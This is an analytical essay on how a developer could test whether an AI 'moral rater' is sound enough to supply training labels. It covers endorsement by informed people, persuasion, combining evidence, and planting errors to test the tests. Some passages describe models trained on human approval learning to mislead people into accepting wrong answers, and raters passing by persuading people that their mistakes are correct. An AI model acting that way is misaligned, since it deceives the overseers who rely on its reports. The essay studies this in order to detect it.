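Recruiting hundreds of people is expensive, but having models play the informed participants is risky because their ratings can stay almost the same when a scenario's moral meaning changes. In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) took 30 short moral scenarios that people and models rated almost identically, then changed a few letters or words in each to alter its meaning. In one, a person cuts off an elder's beard "to shame him", which became "to shave him". On a scale from −4 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely ethical), people's average rating rose from −2.9 to 0.5, while GPT-4o mini's rose only from −3.9 to −3.8. Newer models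 may well rate the two versions differently, but simulated participants would probably still share many of the rater's errors, which a developer wants real people to catch.

### Verdicts, reasons and authority

Someone who agrees with a verdict may be endorsing only that verdict. They may also accept the rater's reasons, or trust the rater enough to rely on verdicts they haven't seen. A developer who trains on thousands of labels needs that trust, because nobody will read most of the labels.

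People can like a model's advice even if they would rather get advice from a human. Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026), in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, used dilemmas from The Ethicist, the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah's New York Times column. People asked whose advice they would rather receive chose an AI system over a human expert 27% of the time. A separate group read GPT-4's advice and Appiah's, both labeled with their source, and found GPT-4's more useful 47% of the time. Meincke and colleagues acknowledge that the two groups answered slightly different questions, so reading the advice may not explain the whole difference.

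A few impressive examples aren't enough reason for people to trust verdicts they haven't seen. The developer should show them a random sample of the rater's verdicts, because a sample the developer picks may leave out the embarrassing ones.

People can also endorse a verdict without endorsing the reasons given for it. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues, August 2026) compared people and models on 500 short cases adapted from the ETHICS benchmark. Three people judged each case, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 each matched their majority verdict on between 88% and 89% of cases.

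For some of the cases, people and models also chose which moral principles supported their verdicts, from a list that included avoiding harm, keeping promises and showing respect. Machidon and colleagues measured the overlap by dividing the number of principles that both chose by the number that at least one chose. If a person picks harm and promises while a model picks harm and respect, the overlap is one third. The average overlaps were:

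| Type of case | Two people | A person and a model | Two leading models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday wrongs | 0.420 | 0.350 | 0.687 |
| Excuses for not doing a duty | 0.265 | 0.235 | 0.478 |

The reasons people and models give overlap only a little less than the reasons two people give, though this overlap is low compared with the 88% agreement on verdicts. Much of the difference in reasons is therefore normal variation between people.

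Stronger evidence comes from the models' consistent preference for certain reasons. In one case, a driver refuses to pay cash at a toll booth because they stole the car. All three people and all the models rejected this excuse. Two of the people called it irrelevant to the duty to pay, while all the models classified it as morally wrong, apparently because of the theft. In cases about excuses, people cited promise-keeping more than any other principle, while models cited it much less often and put more weight on harm, respect and justice.

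For example, suppose people condemn the secret gift in the deathbed promise case because it breaks a promise, while the rater condemns it because it disrespects the dead. The developer then changes the case so that the friend asks for the money to go to the nephew but the man never agrees. People now have much less reason to object, but the rater may object as strongly as before. A model trained on the rater's labels could therefore misjudge the changed case, even though everyone endorsed the original verdict.

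So the developer should ask people for their reasons as well as their verdicts, then test both on variants of the case. The variants are important because a model's stated reasons may not be what led to its verdict, as Machidon and colleagues warn.

### Blind ratings of moral advice

Several experiments have asked people to rate moral advice without telling them whether a person or a model wrote it. Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024), in *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, showed nearly 300 American adults ten pairs of short passages explaining why an act was or wasn't wrong. In each pair, GPT-4 wrote one passage and a university student wrote the other, with the student passages chosen as the best from a class of 68. People still rated GPT-4's passages as more intelligent, fair, trustworthy and virtuous, and agreed with them more, though they saw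 no clear difference in compassion. The typical participant sided with GPT-4 in about two more pairs than with the student.

Dillion, Mondal and colleagues (2025) set a higher standard by comparing GPT-4o with Appiah. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*, 900 people evaluated advice on 50 dilemmas and rated GPT-4o's advice as more morally correct, trustworthy and thoughtful than Appiah's. The ratings for nuance did not differ significantly.

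These participants were all members of the public, who might miss mistakes that an expert would notice. Meincke and colleagues therefore included a small panel of academics and clergy in a blind comparison of advice from GPT-4 and Appiah. The eleven experts who compared the two side by side preferred GPT-4's advice 55.5% of the time, but with so few people this result is consistent with no preference. Across all participants in the comparison, who also included business students and members of the public, the figure was 57%.

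These results show that people often find moral advice from models much weaker than current ones at least as good as a respected human's. They don't show whether the advice was correct. Scientific American reports that Dillion and colleagues, in their preprint, credited language models with human-level expertise in moral reasoning in some respects. In the title of the published version, they claim only that the model rivals an expert in "perceived moral expertise", which is closer to what the experiment measured.

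Style can affect how good a moral argument seems. In the comparison with students, GPT-4's passages were longer on average (405 characters against 324). *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* (2025), a published reply to that experiment, attributes GPT-4's higher ratings to style. Meincke and colleagues tried to reduce this problem by giving GPT-4 a sample of Appiah's writing to imitate, but say they still can't separate the substance of the advice from its smooth delivery.

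Some of the cases also left little room for moral disagreement. In one pair, both passages explained why it is wrong to rob a stranger at gunpoint, so a preference for GPT-4's passage shows who explained the verdict better, but not who would judge a hard case correctly. In the deathbed promise case, a skilled writer could produce an excellent page for either side, and if there is a right answer, at least one of those pages would defend the wrong one.

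### How a rater can win its own approval

In the other tests, the developer compares the rater's verdict with something else. Here, the rater's words can change the opinions the developer uses to judge it, so a persuasive rater could pass by convincing people that its mistakes are correct.

Lyu, Kim and colleagues reported in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (April 2026) that conversations with a model can change people's moral views for at least two weeks. They built two versions of GPT-4o, one that argued from duties and rules and one that argued from consequences. In the first experiment, 124 people judged 20 moral dilemmas alone. A week later they discussed the same dilemmas with one of the models and judged them again, and two weeks later they judged them alone once more.

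In half of the dilemmas, harming someone would produce the best overall result, and in the other half it would not. Someone who cares only about consequences should reject the harm only in the second half, while someone who follows a strict rule against harm should reject it in both. The researchers used this difference to estimate two separate tendencies for each person:

utilitarian tendency U = share of harms rejected when harm does little good − share rejected when it does the most good

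deontological tendency D = share of harms rejected when harm does the most good / (1 − U)

For example, a person who rejects 90% of the harms that do little good and 60% of those that do the most good has a U of 0.3 and a D of about 0.86.

People who talked to the duty model became more deontological, and people who talked to the other model became more utilitarian. Right after the conversations, the two groups differed by 0.90 standard deviations in deontological tendency and 0.98 in utilitarian tendency. Two weeks later, the differences were 0.53 and 0.73. Lyu and colleagues call the decay slight, although the deontological difference shrank by about two-fifths. Some of the remaining difference may have come from people remembering their earlier answers, because they judged the same dilemmas each time.

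The influence also seemed to extend to topics nobody had discussed. In a second experiment with 274 Americans, the shift towards duties coincided with lower support for policies such as compulsory organ donation and mandatory vaccination.

This is a serious problem for the endorsement test, because the two models argued from opposing theories and both had lasting effects. Waiting two weeks to check whether people still agree with a rater filters out brief enthusiasm, but it can't show that the rater is right, since a rater with the opposing theory might have persuaded them for just as long.

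Training on human approval may make the problem worse. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen and colleagues trained models with rewards meant to predict human approval, then gave people a few minutes to decide whether the models' answers were correct. The training didn't make the models more accurate, but it raised the rate at which people accepted wrong answers by about 24 percentage points on reading questions and 18 on programming tasks. More time might have helped people catch the errors.

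Without an answer key, a developer could mistake a more persuasive rater for a more accurate one. Suppose half of a rater's verdicts are right, and people endorse 80% of the right ones and 40% of the wrong ones. An endorsed verdict then has a 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.4), or 67%, chance of being right. If the rater becomes more persuasive and people endorse 64% of its wrong verdicts, that chance falls to 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.64), or 56%. But the overall endorsement rate rises from 60% to 72%, so the developer would probably think the rater had improved.

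The developer can measure the effect of persuasion by randomly giving half the participants the rater's real verdict and the other half the opposite verdict. The same model defends each verdict as well as it can. If 80% endorse the nephew verdict and 75% endorse the hospital verdict after reading the case for it, most people are endorsing whatever they read. If the figures are 80% and 30%, the content of the verdict matters much more.

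Even this comparison becomes less useful once a rater has been influential for years. If many people talk to models trained on the rater's labels, they will come to the test with opinions the rater helped form. Recording people's opinions before releasing such a model would at least give the developer a baseline.

### Checking a better judge

An idealized rater is most valuable when it judges better than people do, but people's approval tells us least in those cases because they may reject the rater's verdict through their own mistake. When informed people can reliably judge a case themselves, the developer can ask them and may not need a rater.

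A rater that only matched informed people would still be useful, because it could judge thousands of cases in the days people need to deliberate. People could check a random sample and let the rater label the rest. But the rater would then only be a faster substitute for informed human judgment, and its designers hoped it would improve on that judgment.

Some evidence suggests that expert standards can make a model look worse than it is. MoReBench, a benchmark of moral dilemmas, scores models' answers against lists of points that philosophers think a good answer should contain. Leading models typically covered 60% to 75% of these points. Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, instead asked models to write such lists themselves. On 100 cases, the lists from three leading models included 84% to 89% of the philosophers' points. On another 100 cases, across eleven models,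 they counted 5,748 points that appeared only on the models' lists and 2,542 that appeared only on the philosophers'.

Zhu and Lazar also found that 44% of the philosophers' criteria were too specific by the benchmark's own rules. Rewriting them raised the models' average score from 70.9 to 89.3, so part of the apparent gap between models and experts came from how the experts had written their criteria.

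However, GPT-5.4 decided which criteria were too specific and proposed the new wording, and another model reviewed its proposals. Models therefore helped write the standard on which they then did better. About 45% of the models' extra points also concerned practical wisdom or the framing of an answer, such as connecting the reasoning to the conclusion. And a longer list doesn't determine how much each point should count, so Smart and Ross could agree on every consideration in the deathbed case and still disagree about the savings.

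People may not need to be as good as the rater to check it, because they can recognize a good argument they could never have found. Few people would have discovered a proof that there are infinitely many prime numbers, but many can follow Euclid's. Similarly, the rater might point out that the dying friend would have written a will if the man hadn't promised to help, so the secret gift takes away a choice the friend could have made. Someone who had never thought of this can check whether it is true and decide whether it matters.

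This seems right about arguments that draw attention to a missing fact, a forgotten person or a contradiction. It is less convincing when people disagree about how much weight to give each consideration. A careful reader can in principle find the faulty step in a false proof, but Smart's argument and Ross's both seem to consist of reasonable steps and still lead to opposite conclusions. If a person finds each of them convincing on its own, that feeling can't be a reliable sign of truth.

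A developer can measure how well people recognize good arguments by using questions with known answers. People would read equally polished arguments for right and wrong answers, and the developer would measure how much more often they accepted the right answers. Poor results would be a clear warning, but good results would be only mildly reassuring, as when measuring raters' shared errors.

It may also help to divide a moral argument into steps and have different people judge each step without knowing the conclusion. Their feelings about the conclusion then give them no reason to reject a sound step or excuse a weak one. If people accept every step of the argument for the nephew but reject its conclusion, they have to give up one of these judgments. The developer can learn from their choice what the dispute is about, but not whether they chose correctly, because a sensible person may decide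 that an absurd conclusion refutes a plausible premise.

### Who counts as informed

Moral philosophers already know the arguments, but they still show the order and wording effects described earlier. Schwitzgebel and Cushman found that the effects were no smaller among philosophers who claimed expertise on the issues or said they already had a stable opinion. In an earlier study, *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (2012), they found that the order in which philosophers read a set of cases also influenced which general principles they accepted afterwards. A panel of philosophers could therefore endorse the rater's reasons partly because of the order of its briefing material. To detect this, the developer can give different groups the same material in different orders.

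Experts also disagree, so the choice of expert can determine the answer. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* discusses MedEthEx, an early program that learned to give moral advice in medicine from one ethicist's verdicts. It needed a definite answer for every training case, so it couldn't learn from two ethicists who disagreed. Medical ethicists disagree about individual cases, general principles and whole ethical frameworks. If a developer tested a rater only on followers of Ross, their endorsement of the nephew verdict would be weak evidence that it was correct.

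A better definition of "informed" wouldn't depend on anyone's conclusions. The developer could require people to answer factual questions about the case correctly and to explain each side's argument well enough that its supporters accept the explanation. Someone who can explain both Smart's and Ross's arguments this well understands the dispute, whichever verdict they reach.

Whoever writes the briefing can also influence the result. In the deathbed case, a briefing that names the patients but describes the friend in one dry sentence could favour the hospital without saying anything false. Fishkin's method addresses this by having experts from opposing sides check the materials, but somebody still has to decide which sides to include. It would be safer for two teams to write separate briefings, with each given to half of the participants. If the groups then reach different verdicts, the developer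 knows that the endorsement depends on who selected the information.

The people a decision affects most may also be missing from the discussion. The Dallas sample consisted of registered voters, so it excluded the refugees whose admission they discussed. Patients from the waiting list could attend a discussion of the deathbed promise, but the dead friend's side would depend on whoever spoke for him. A panel also can't consult people who haven't been born yet, so its approval reflects the opinion of its own time, as a backtest's answer key does. A developer who reports that informed people endorsed a rater should therefore publish the briefing and say who wrote it, so that people who think it left something out can repeat the test with their own briefing.

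## What the tests show in combination

Passing any one of these tests is only modest evidence for a rater, and not enough reason to train on its verdicts. Passing four can make a strong case, but it can also provide no more evidence than passing one.

Here, a sound rater is one whose verdicts are right often enough for the developer's purpose. The likelihood ratio of a pass is how many times more likely a sound rater is to pass the test than an unsound one. As Stegenga and Menon (2017) explain in *Robustness and Independent Evidence*, we multiply the old odds that a hypothesis is true by this ratio to get the new odds.

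Suppose 80% of sound raters and 40% of unsound ones pass each test, so each pass has a likelihood ratio of 2. The developer starts with even odds that the rater is sound. If the tests are independent, four passes raise the odds to 16 to 1 (2 × 2 × 2 × 2), a probability of about 94%. Independence here means that passing one test doesn't change the chance of passing another, either among sound raters or among unsound ones.

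Now suppose that all four tests measure whether the rater has absorbed present-day educated opinion. A rater then passes all four if it has absorbed that opinion and fails all four otherwise. The first pass moves the odds to 2 to 1, a probability of 67%. The other three passes add no evidence, because the developer could have predicted them from the first. Overlapping tests therefore have the same problem as overlapping raters.

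Four passes can even be weaker evidence than one. Suppose sound raters pass each test 80% of the time. A quarter of unsound raters are mimics that pass every test, and the rest pass each test only 20% of the time. An unsound rater then has a 40% chance of passing any one test (0.25 + 0.75 × 0.2), so a sound rater is twice as likely to pass it. A sound rater passes all four tests 41% of the time (0.8⁴), and an unsound rater does so about 25% of the time, nearly always because it is a mimic. The ratio for a perfect record is therefore only about 1.6. Sound raters sometimes fail a test and mimics never do, which makes a perfect record slightly suspicious. Stegenga and Menon prove more generally that several pieces of evidence can each support a hypothesis but together support it less than one of them does alone.

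These percentages are invented, and a developer who wants real ones has to find out how often unsound raters pass.

### Ruling out the other explanations

In the 1950s and 1960s, biologists kept seeing a small structure inside bacteria and named it the mesosome. They saw it with electron microscopes and light microscopes, in samples preserved in several ways, and research into its function continued into the 1970s. Most scientists eventually concluded that preparing the samples had created it. Stegenga and Menon use the case to show how methods that look different can share a false assumption and so give the same wrong result. A shared assumption is dangerous if it is doubtful, but not if it is very well established, as the optics of a microscope are.

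In 1827, Robert Brown noticed pollen grains jiggling in water. He first suspected that the cause was peculiar to that plant, so he tried pollen from others. He then tried powdered minerals, which also jiggled, and this ruled out a life force. The experiments had a great deal in common, since Brown used water and a microscope throughout. Schupbach argues in *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning* that they were still valuable because each could exclude an explanation that the earlier ones had left open.

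A developer can choose tests in the same way. Four flaws could give a rater a good record without sound judgment: it echoes opinions in its training data, keeps any verdict it reaches, persuades people of whatever it says, or has a specification that describes the wrong judge. The table shows which tests a rater with each flaw would probably fail.

| Test | Echo of training data | Stubbornness | Persuasiveness | Wrong specification |
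|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same verdict under new wording or order | No | No | No | No |
| Same verdict from different specifications | No, if one model plays every judge | No | No | Partly: exposes flaws that the specifications don't share |
| Changes its verdict for good arguments and keeps it against bad ones | No | Yes | No | No |
| Backtest on a model with an early cutoff | Yes, for later opinion | No | Yes, because nobody has to be convinced | Partly: exposes flaws that matter in the historical cases |
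| Endorsement, with half the participants given the opposite verdict | No, if participants share the opinion | No | Yes | Partly: people may notice what the specification left out |

The consistency check rules out none of the four. It is still worth running because it catches a rater whose verdicts depend on wording. But a developer who has already run three kinds of rewording will learn more from an argument test than from a fourth kind of rewording.

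The column for training data is the most worrying. Only the backtest can rule out that a model is repeating later opinion, and it requires a vintage model. A good result would show that the idealizing prompt can move that model beyond the opinions it learned. But the developer's labels come from a current model, which might respond to the same prompt by repeating what educated people now think. So a rater could pass every test in the table and still be repeating current opinion.

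### Measuring something nobody can see

Psychologists have a similar problem because they can't measure anxiety directly. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) advises them to treat anxiety as a construct, an attribute they infer from many observations because no single one defines it. A test has construct validity to the extent that its scores reflect the construct.

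Finding no correlation can be as useful as finding one when working out what a test measures. Suppose people who score high on a new anxiety test also sweat more when told they have failed an exam. The test might measure anxiety or academic ambition. If the scores also match friends' ratings of how tense people are, and have almost no relation to social class or career plans, ambition becomes a less plausible explanation.

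Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, turned this idea into a procedure. Researchers measure several traits, each by several methods, and put all the correlations in one table. Four things should then be true:

- Different methods of measuring the same trait should agree clearly more than chance would produce.
- They should agree more than measures that share neither trait nor method.
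- They should also agree more than measures of different traits that share a method.
- The traits should be related to each other in much the same way whichever methods the researchers use.

Campbell and Fiske give a severe example of this problem from a 1934 study of schoolchildren. When classmates rated one another, their ratings of courtesy and honesty correlated at 0.74. But their ratings of courtesy correlated at only 0.13 with a word-association test of courtesy. The ratings probably reflected a general impression of each child, an error psychologists call a halo effect.

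Moral raters could easily benefit from a halo too. People may endorse a verdict because the rater writes well, sounds careful or shares their politics. To check, a developer could measure each of these traits in two ways:

| Trait | From people's ratings | From the rater's choices |
|---|---|---|
| Moral soundness | Informed people endorse its verdicts | It changes its verdict when a fact changes that all sides consider relevant, and not otherwise |
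| Fluency | Readers find its reasons well written | It picks the clearer of two passages on a non-moral topic |
| Caution | Readers call its advice cautious | It picks the option that changes least |
| Political leaning | Readers guess which party it would support | It takes one party's side on policy questions |

The developer would collect these eight scores for a few dozen raters and correlate them. If endorsement had a correlation of 0.3 with soundness as measured by choices, but 0.7 with readers' ratings of fluency, the endorsement score would mostly reflect fluent writing. The methods also have to differ substantially. *Coordinates of Capability* (2026) proposes a matrix for language models that compares direct questions with paraphrases and questions in other languages. But comparing a question with its paraphrase is close to measuring reliability, which Campbell and Fiske describe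 as agreement between very similar methods.

Showing that two measures agree is usually easier than showing that they measure one trait and not another. *Evaluating Persona Consistency in LLM User Simulators Without External Reference Annotations* (2026) applied three of the four requirements to language models playing users with assigned personalities. Measures of the same trait agreed significantly in 99% of 360 tests, but only 68% met all three requirements. Respectfulness always met them, while intellectual curiosity and creative imagination often didn't.

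Scores can also correlate with each other as expected and still fail to predict behaviour. Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025), in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, gave 17 models questionnaires on sexism, racism and morality. Sexism and racism scores correlated at 0.47, much as theory and studies of people suggest. But models with lower sexism scores tended to use more stereotyped language in reference letters. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, had a low sexism score but praised a woman's "warm and generous spirit". The models are old, and counting stereotyped words is a rough measure of sexism, but *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) found a similar problem by comparing models' answers to a questionnaire designed for them with ratings of their replies. A developer should therefore include the real labeling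 task among the methods, with the same prompt and format.

The matrix also needs a varied set of raters, and it isn't obvious what should count as a separate rater. Jung and colleagues treat each model as an individual, but note that researchers disagree about this. Giving one model forty different prompts would produce forty rows of data, but the resulting raters might differ far less than forty people do.

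It is harder to decide how soundness should correlate with political leaning. If one party is right about more moral questions, sound raters will agree with it more often, so any correlation the developer expects, including zero, depends on a moral assumption. Cronbach and Meehl illustrate the general difficulty with aggressiveness. If one psychologist counts only open attacks as aggressive and another also counts hidden hostility, the same evidence can convince the first that a test doesn't measure aggressiveness and the second that it does. Smart and Ross would disagree about moral soundness in the same way. Even if both accepted that a rater responds to relevant facts, Ross would think it more sound for giving weight to secret promises, and Smart would think it less sound.

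### Planting errors to test the tests

A developer can make raters known to be flawed, even without being able to find any known to be sound. Psychologists have used a related method. Cronbach and Meehl describe how Stanley Porteus gave his maze test to patients who had had brain surgery. The patients did worse on the maze than before surgery but no worse on ordinary verbal tests, so Porteus argued that the maze was a better measure of the ability to plan.

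Suppose the developer changes the instructions or training of 20 out of 40 raters so that they ignore the interests of hospital patients. A separate team, which doesn't know which raters were altered, runs every test. If 16 of the unaltered raters and 8 of the altered ones pass a test, a pass is evidence against this flaw, with a likelihood ratio of 2.

The team should also count how many raters pass all the tests, which shows directly whether the tests overlap. If four tests were independent and altered raters passed each 40% of the time, about one in 40 altered raters would pass all four. If 5 of the 20 altered raters do, the tests are missing the same flaws. If 8 of the 20 unaltered raters pass all four, the combined ratio is 1.6, compared with about 16 if altered raters passed at the rate expected from independent tests.

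Different tests should catch different versions of this error. Rewording the case probably won't reveal it, since the rater ignores the patients every time. Changing the specification won't reveal it either if the error came from training. An opponent who describes the patients' suffering or a panel that includes patients might expose it. If every briefing also leaves the patients out, the altered rater could pass every test.

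The developer should also build raters with other planted errors, including one that always sides with whoever tells the story, one that treats every promise as absolute and one that repeats majority opinion in elegant prose. Before running the tests, the developer has to check that each error changes some verdicts, because failing to detect an error that changes none doesn't show a weakness in the tests.

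*AllotNet* (Nowak, 2026), a study of humanitarian aid, used planting on a large scale. It aimed to build a small model of how people think scarce aid should be divided. Real choices don't come with a record of the values behind them, so Nowak simulated a population whose values were known. It had eight hidden moral types, which weighted seven criteria differently, and planted biases such as favouring one's own group. The population gave 104 million responses. Nowak fixed the hidden values before training and kept them out of the training data.

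The model recovered the overall ranking of the seven criteria exactly. It sorted people into the hidden types with a score of 0.671, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. It also detected people's bias towards their own group and placed most of that bias in one of its eight components. This matters because Nowak wanted to be able to switch the bias off, and nobody could show that the bias had been removed from a model that had never detected it.

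The model passed all sixteen checks that Nowak had set in advance, but Nowak warns that two of the passes mean less than their titles suggest. One check was titled as if it required better results from one group of sessions than from another, but its pass condition allowed slightly worse results, and the difference turned out to be negligible. Nowak also lowered a threshold for a compressed version of the model after it had failed, and disclosed the change. Developers of moral raters will also be tempted to lower a threshold after a failure, so they should write down what counts as a pass before seeing any results.

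In another check, the model's plans for distributing aid achieved 99.4% of the benefit of the best plans the same search method could find when given the true outcomes. That would mean little if every plan did about equally well, so before training Nowak compared careful targeting with an equal split in the invented world. Careful targeting did better by a factor of 1.39.

All of these results are about the invented world. The simulated people scored their options by adding up weighted criteria, exactly as the model assumes people do. The model also had eight components for the eight planted types. Real people might follow rules that no weighted sum can represent, or differ in subtler ways. Nowak says that none of this is a finding about people and that recovering a planted pattern shows nothing about human values.

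Planted errors in moral raters have the same limit. If the tests catch 19 of 20 raters altered to ignore patients, the developer has good evidence that the tests can detect that error at that strength. The unaltered raters may still share some other error that nobody thought to plant, and the tests can't reveal it if their designers share it too. People who saw nothing wrong with slavery wouldn't have planted indifference to slaves as an error.

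### When the tests disagree

Suppose the rater keeps a verdict through every objection, but most informed people reject that verdict. The rater may be stubborn, the briefing may have misled people, or the rater may have noticed something they missed. The question may also have no single right answer. Cronbach and Meehl point out that when two tests of the same construct disagree, the disagreement alone can't show whether one of the tests is wrong or the idea of what they measure is wrong.

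When test results conflict, the developer should first look for the cause. If the rater also ignores a newly discovered letter that settles the matter, it is probably stubborn. If a second briefing reverses people's opinion, the endorsement result is unreliable. The developer should decide beforehand which findings would disqualify a test, to avoid dropping whichever result is inconvenient.

Some failures should disqualify a rater outright. If it endorses opposite verdicts when the options swap places, people's approval doesn't resolve the contradiction, because they endorsed only the version they saw. Other failures just lower the odds that the rater is sound. In the opening example, sound raters fail a test 20% of the time and unsound ones 60%, so each failure cuts those odds to a third and each pass doubles them. Starting from even odds, three independent passes and one failure give 8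 × 1/3, or about 2.7 to 1. The rater is still more likely sound than not, but the developer has much less reason to rely on it than if it had only the three passes.

If the conflict remains, the developer has three main options.

The developer can **abstain** by leaving the case unlabeled. This makes most sense when disputed cases are rare, or when the developer can label nearby undisputed cases for the trained model to extrapolate from.

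The developer can keep the label but lower its weight, so that it has less influence on training. This works well if the errors are scattered, because they partly cancel out, but badly if the rater makes the same mistake about every promise to the dead. A thousand such labels at a fifth of the normal weight influence the model about as much as two hundred at full weight, all in the same direction. The developer also shouldn't express doubt by changing a score of -4 to -2, because that would teach the model that the act is less wrong when the developer is only less sure.

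Referring the case to people is the best choice when a mistake would seriously harm someone and people have time to decide. Nowak adopts a strict version for aid, in which the system may queue cases for human review but may never reject anyone on its own. Reviewers should form an opinion before they see the rater's verdict, because otherwise they may simply adopt it. Referral is less attractive when the reviewers are the same people whose judgment is in doubt, though they can still take responsibility for the decision and hear an appeal.

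### How much evidence each use needs

A developer who is 70% sure of a verdict has enough evidence for some uses and far too little for others. Suppose a right label does an amount of good b and a wrong one does an amount of harm h, while no label does neither. Using a label with probability p of being right is worthwhile if p × b is greater than (1 − p) × h, or

p > h / (b + h)

If one person asks for advice and can easily ignore it, the good and the harm may be about equal. The developer then needs only slightly more than 50% confidence, provided the rater admits its uncertainty. If the label will shape a model that talks to millions of people, a mistake will spread widely and be hard to trace. If the harm is then nine times the good, the developer needs more than 90% confidence, or odds better than 9 to 1. Starting from even odds, four tests with a likelihood ratio of 2 each would be enough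 if they were independent, since they would give odds of 16 to 1, but not if their results all had a single cause.

The starting odds matter too. If only one rater in ten is sound, the same four independent passes give odds of 16 to 9, or a 64% chance that the rater is sound, which may be enough for advice but not for training.

In the experiments by Lyu and colleagues, talking to a model changed people's moral views for at least two weeks, so a model that advises millions of users may need to meet nearly the same standard as one that supplies labels. A rater that only selects cases for people to review can meet a lower standard, as long as people also check a random sample of the cases it doesn't select.

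### Deciding about the deathbed promise

The rater gave the secret gift to the hospital a -4. Suppose the developer now has these results, all invented:

- The verdict doesn't depend on the order of the options, and the score doesn't rise when the nephew becomes poor.
- The impartial spectator and the panel side with the nephew. The person who reflects for years sides with whichever view they started from.
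- The rater changes its verdict when a letter releases the man from his promise, and ignores a bare claim that experts favour the hospital.
- The rater ends up favouring the nephew in 15 of the 24 possible orders of four arguments.
- Support for the nephew among informed people rises from 45% to 60%, with no change in the control group.

The rater looks careful and fairly open to reasons. But a consistent follower of Smart would also pass the order check, accept the letter and ignore the experts, so these results aren't evidence for either verdict on the gift. Their likelihood ratio is 2 or more on whether the rater is careless, and about 1 on whether the gift is wrong.

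The results from the specifications and the informed people bear on the verdict. Suppose the developer starts from even odds and judges each result to be one and a half times as likely if the gift is wrong as if it isn't. If the results are independent, together they raise the odds that the gift is wrong to 2.25 to 1, or about 69%. If both came from a common habit of treating a dying wish with respect, they raise the odds only to 1.5 to 1, or 60%. The 15 orders out of 24 are too close to an even split to add much.

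This result is enough for the rater to state a leaning when it gives advice. It can tell the man that it thinks he should keep his promise, give him both Smart's and Ross's arguments, and say that informed people remain divided. But the result doesn't meet the 90% threshold for training in this example, so the developer should leave the secret gift unlabeled. Giving the -4 less weight wouldn't be enough, because the same doubt applies to every promise of this kind and the errors wouldn't cancel out.

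The developer can still use the cases around it. A model can learn at full weight that the man may not keep the money for himself. It can also learn that he may give it to the hospital if the letter is genuine and the money is his to direct, because Smart and Ross would agree. If the model later meets a real person in the man's position, it can explain the dispute and leave the choice to him.
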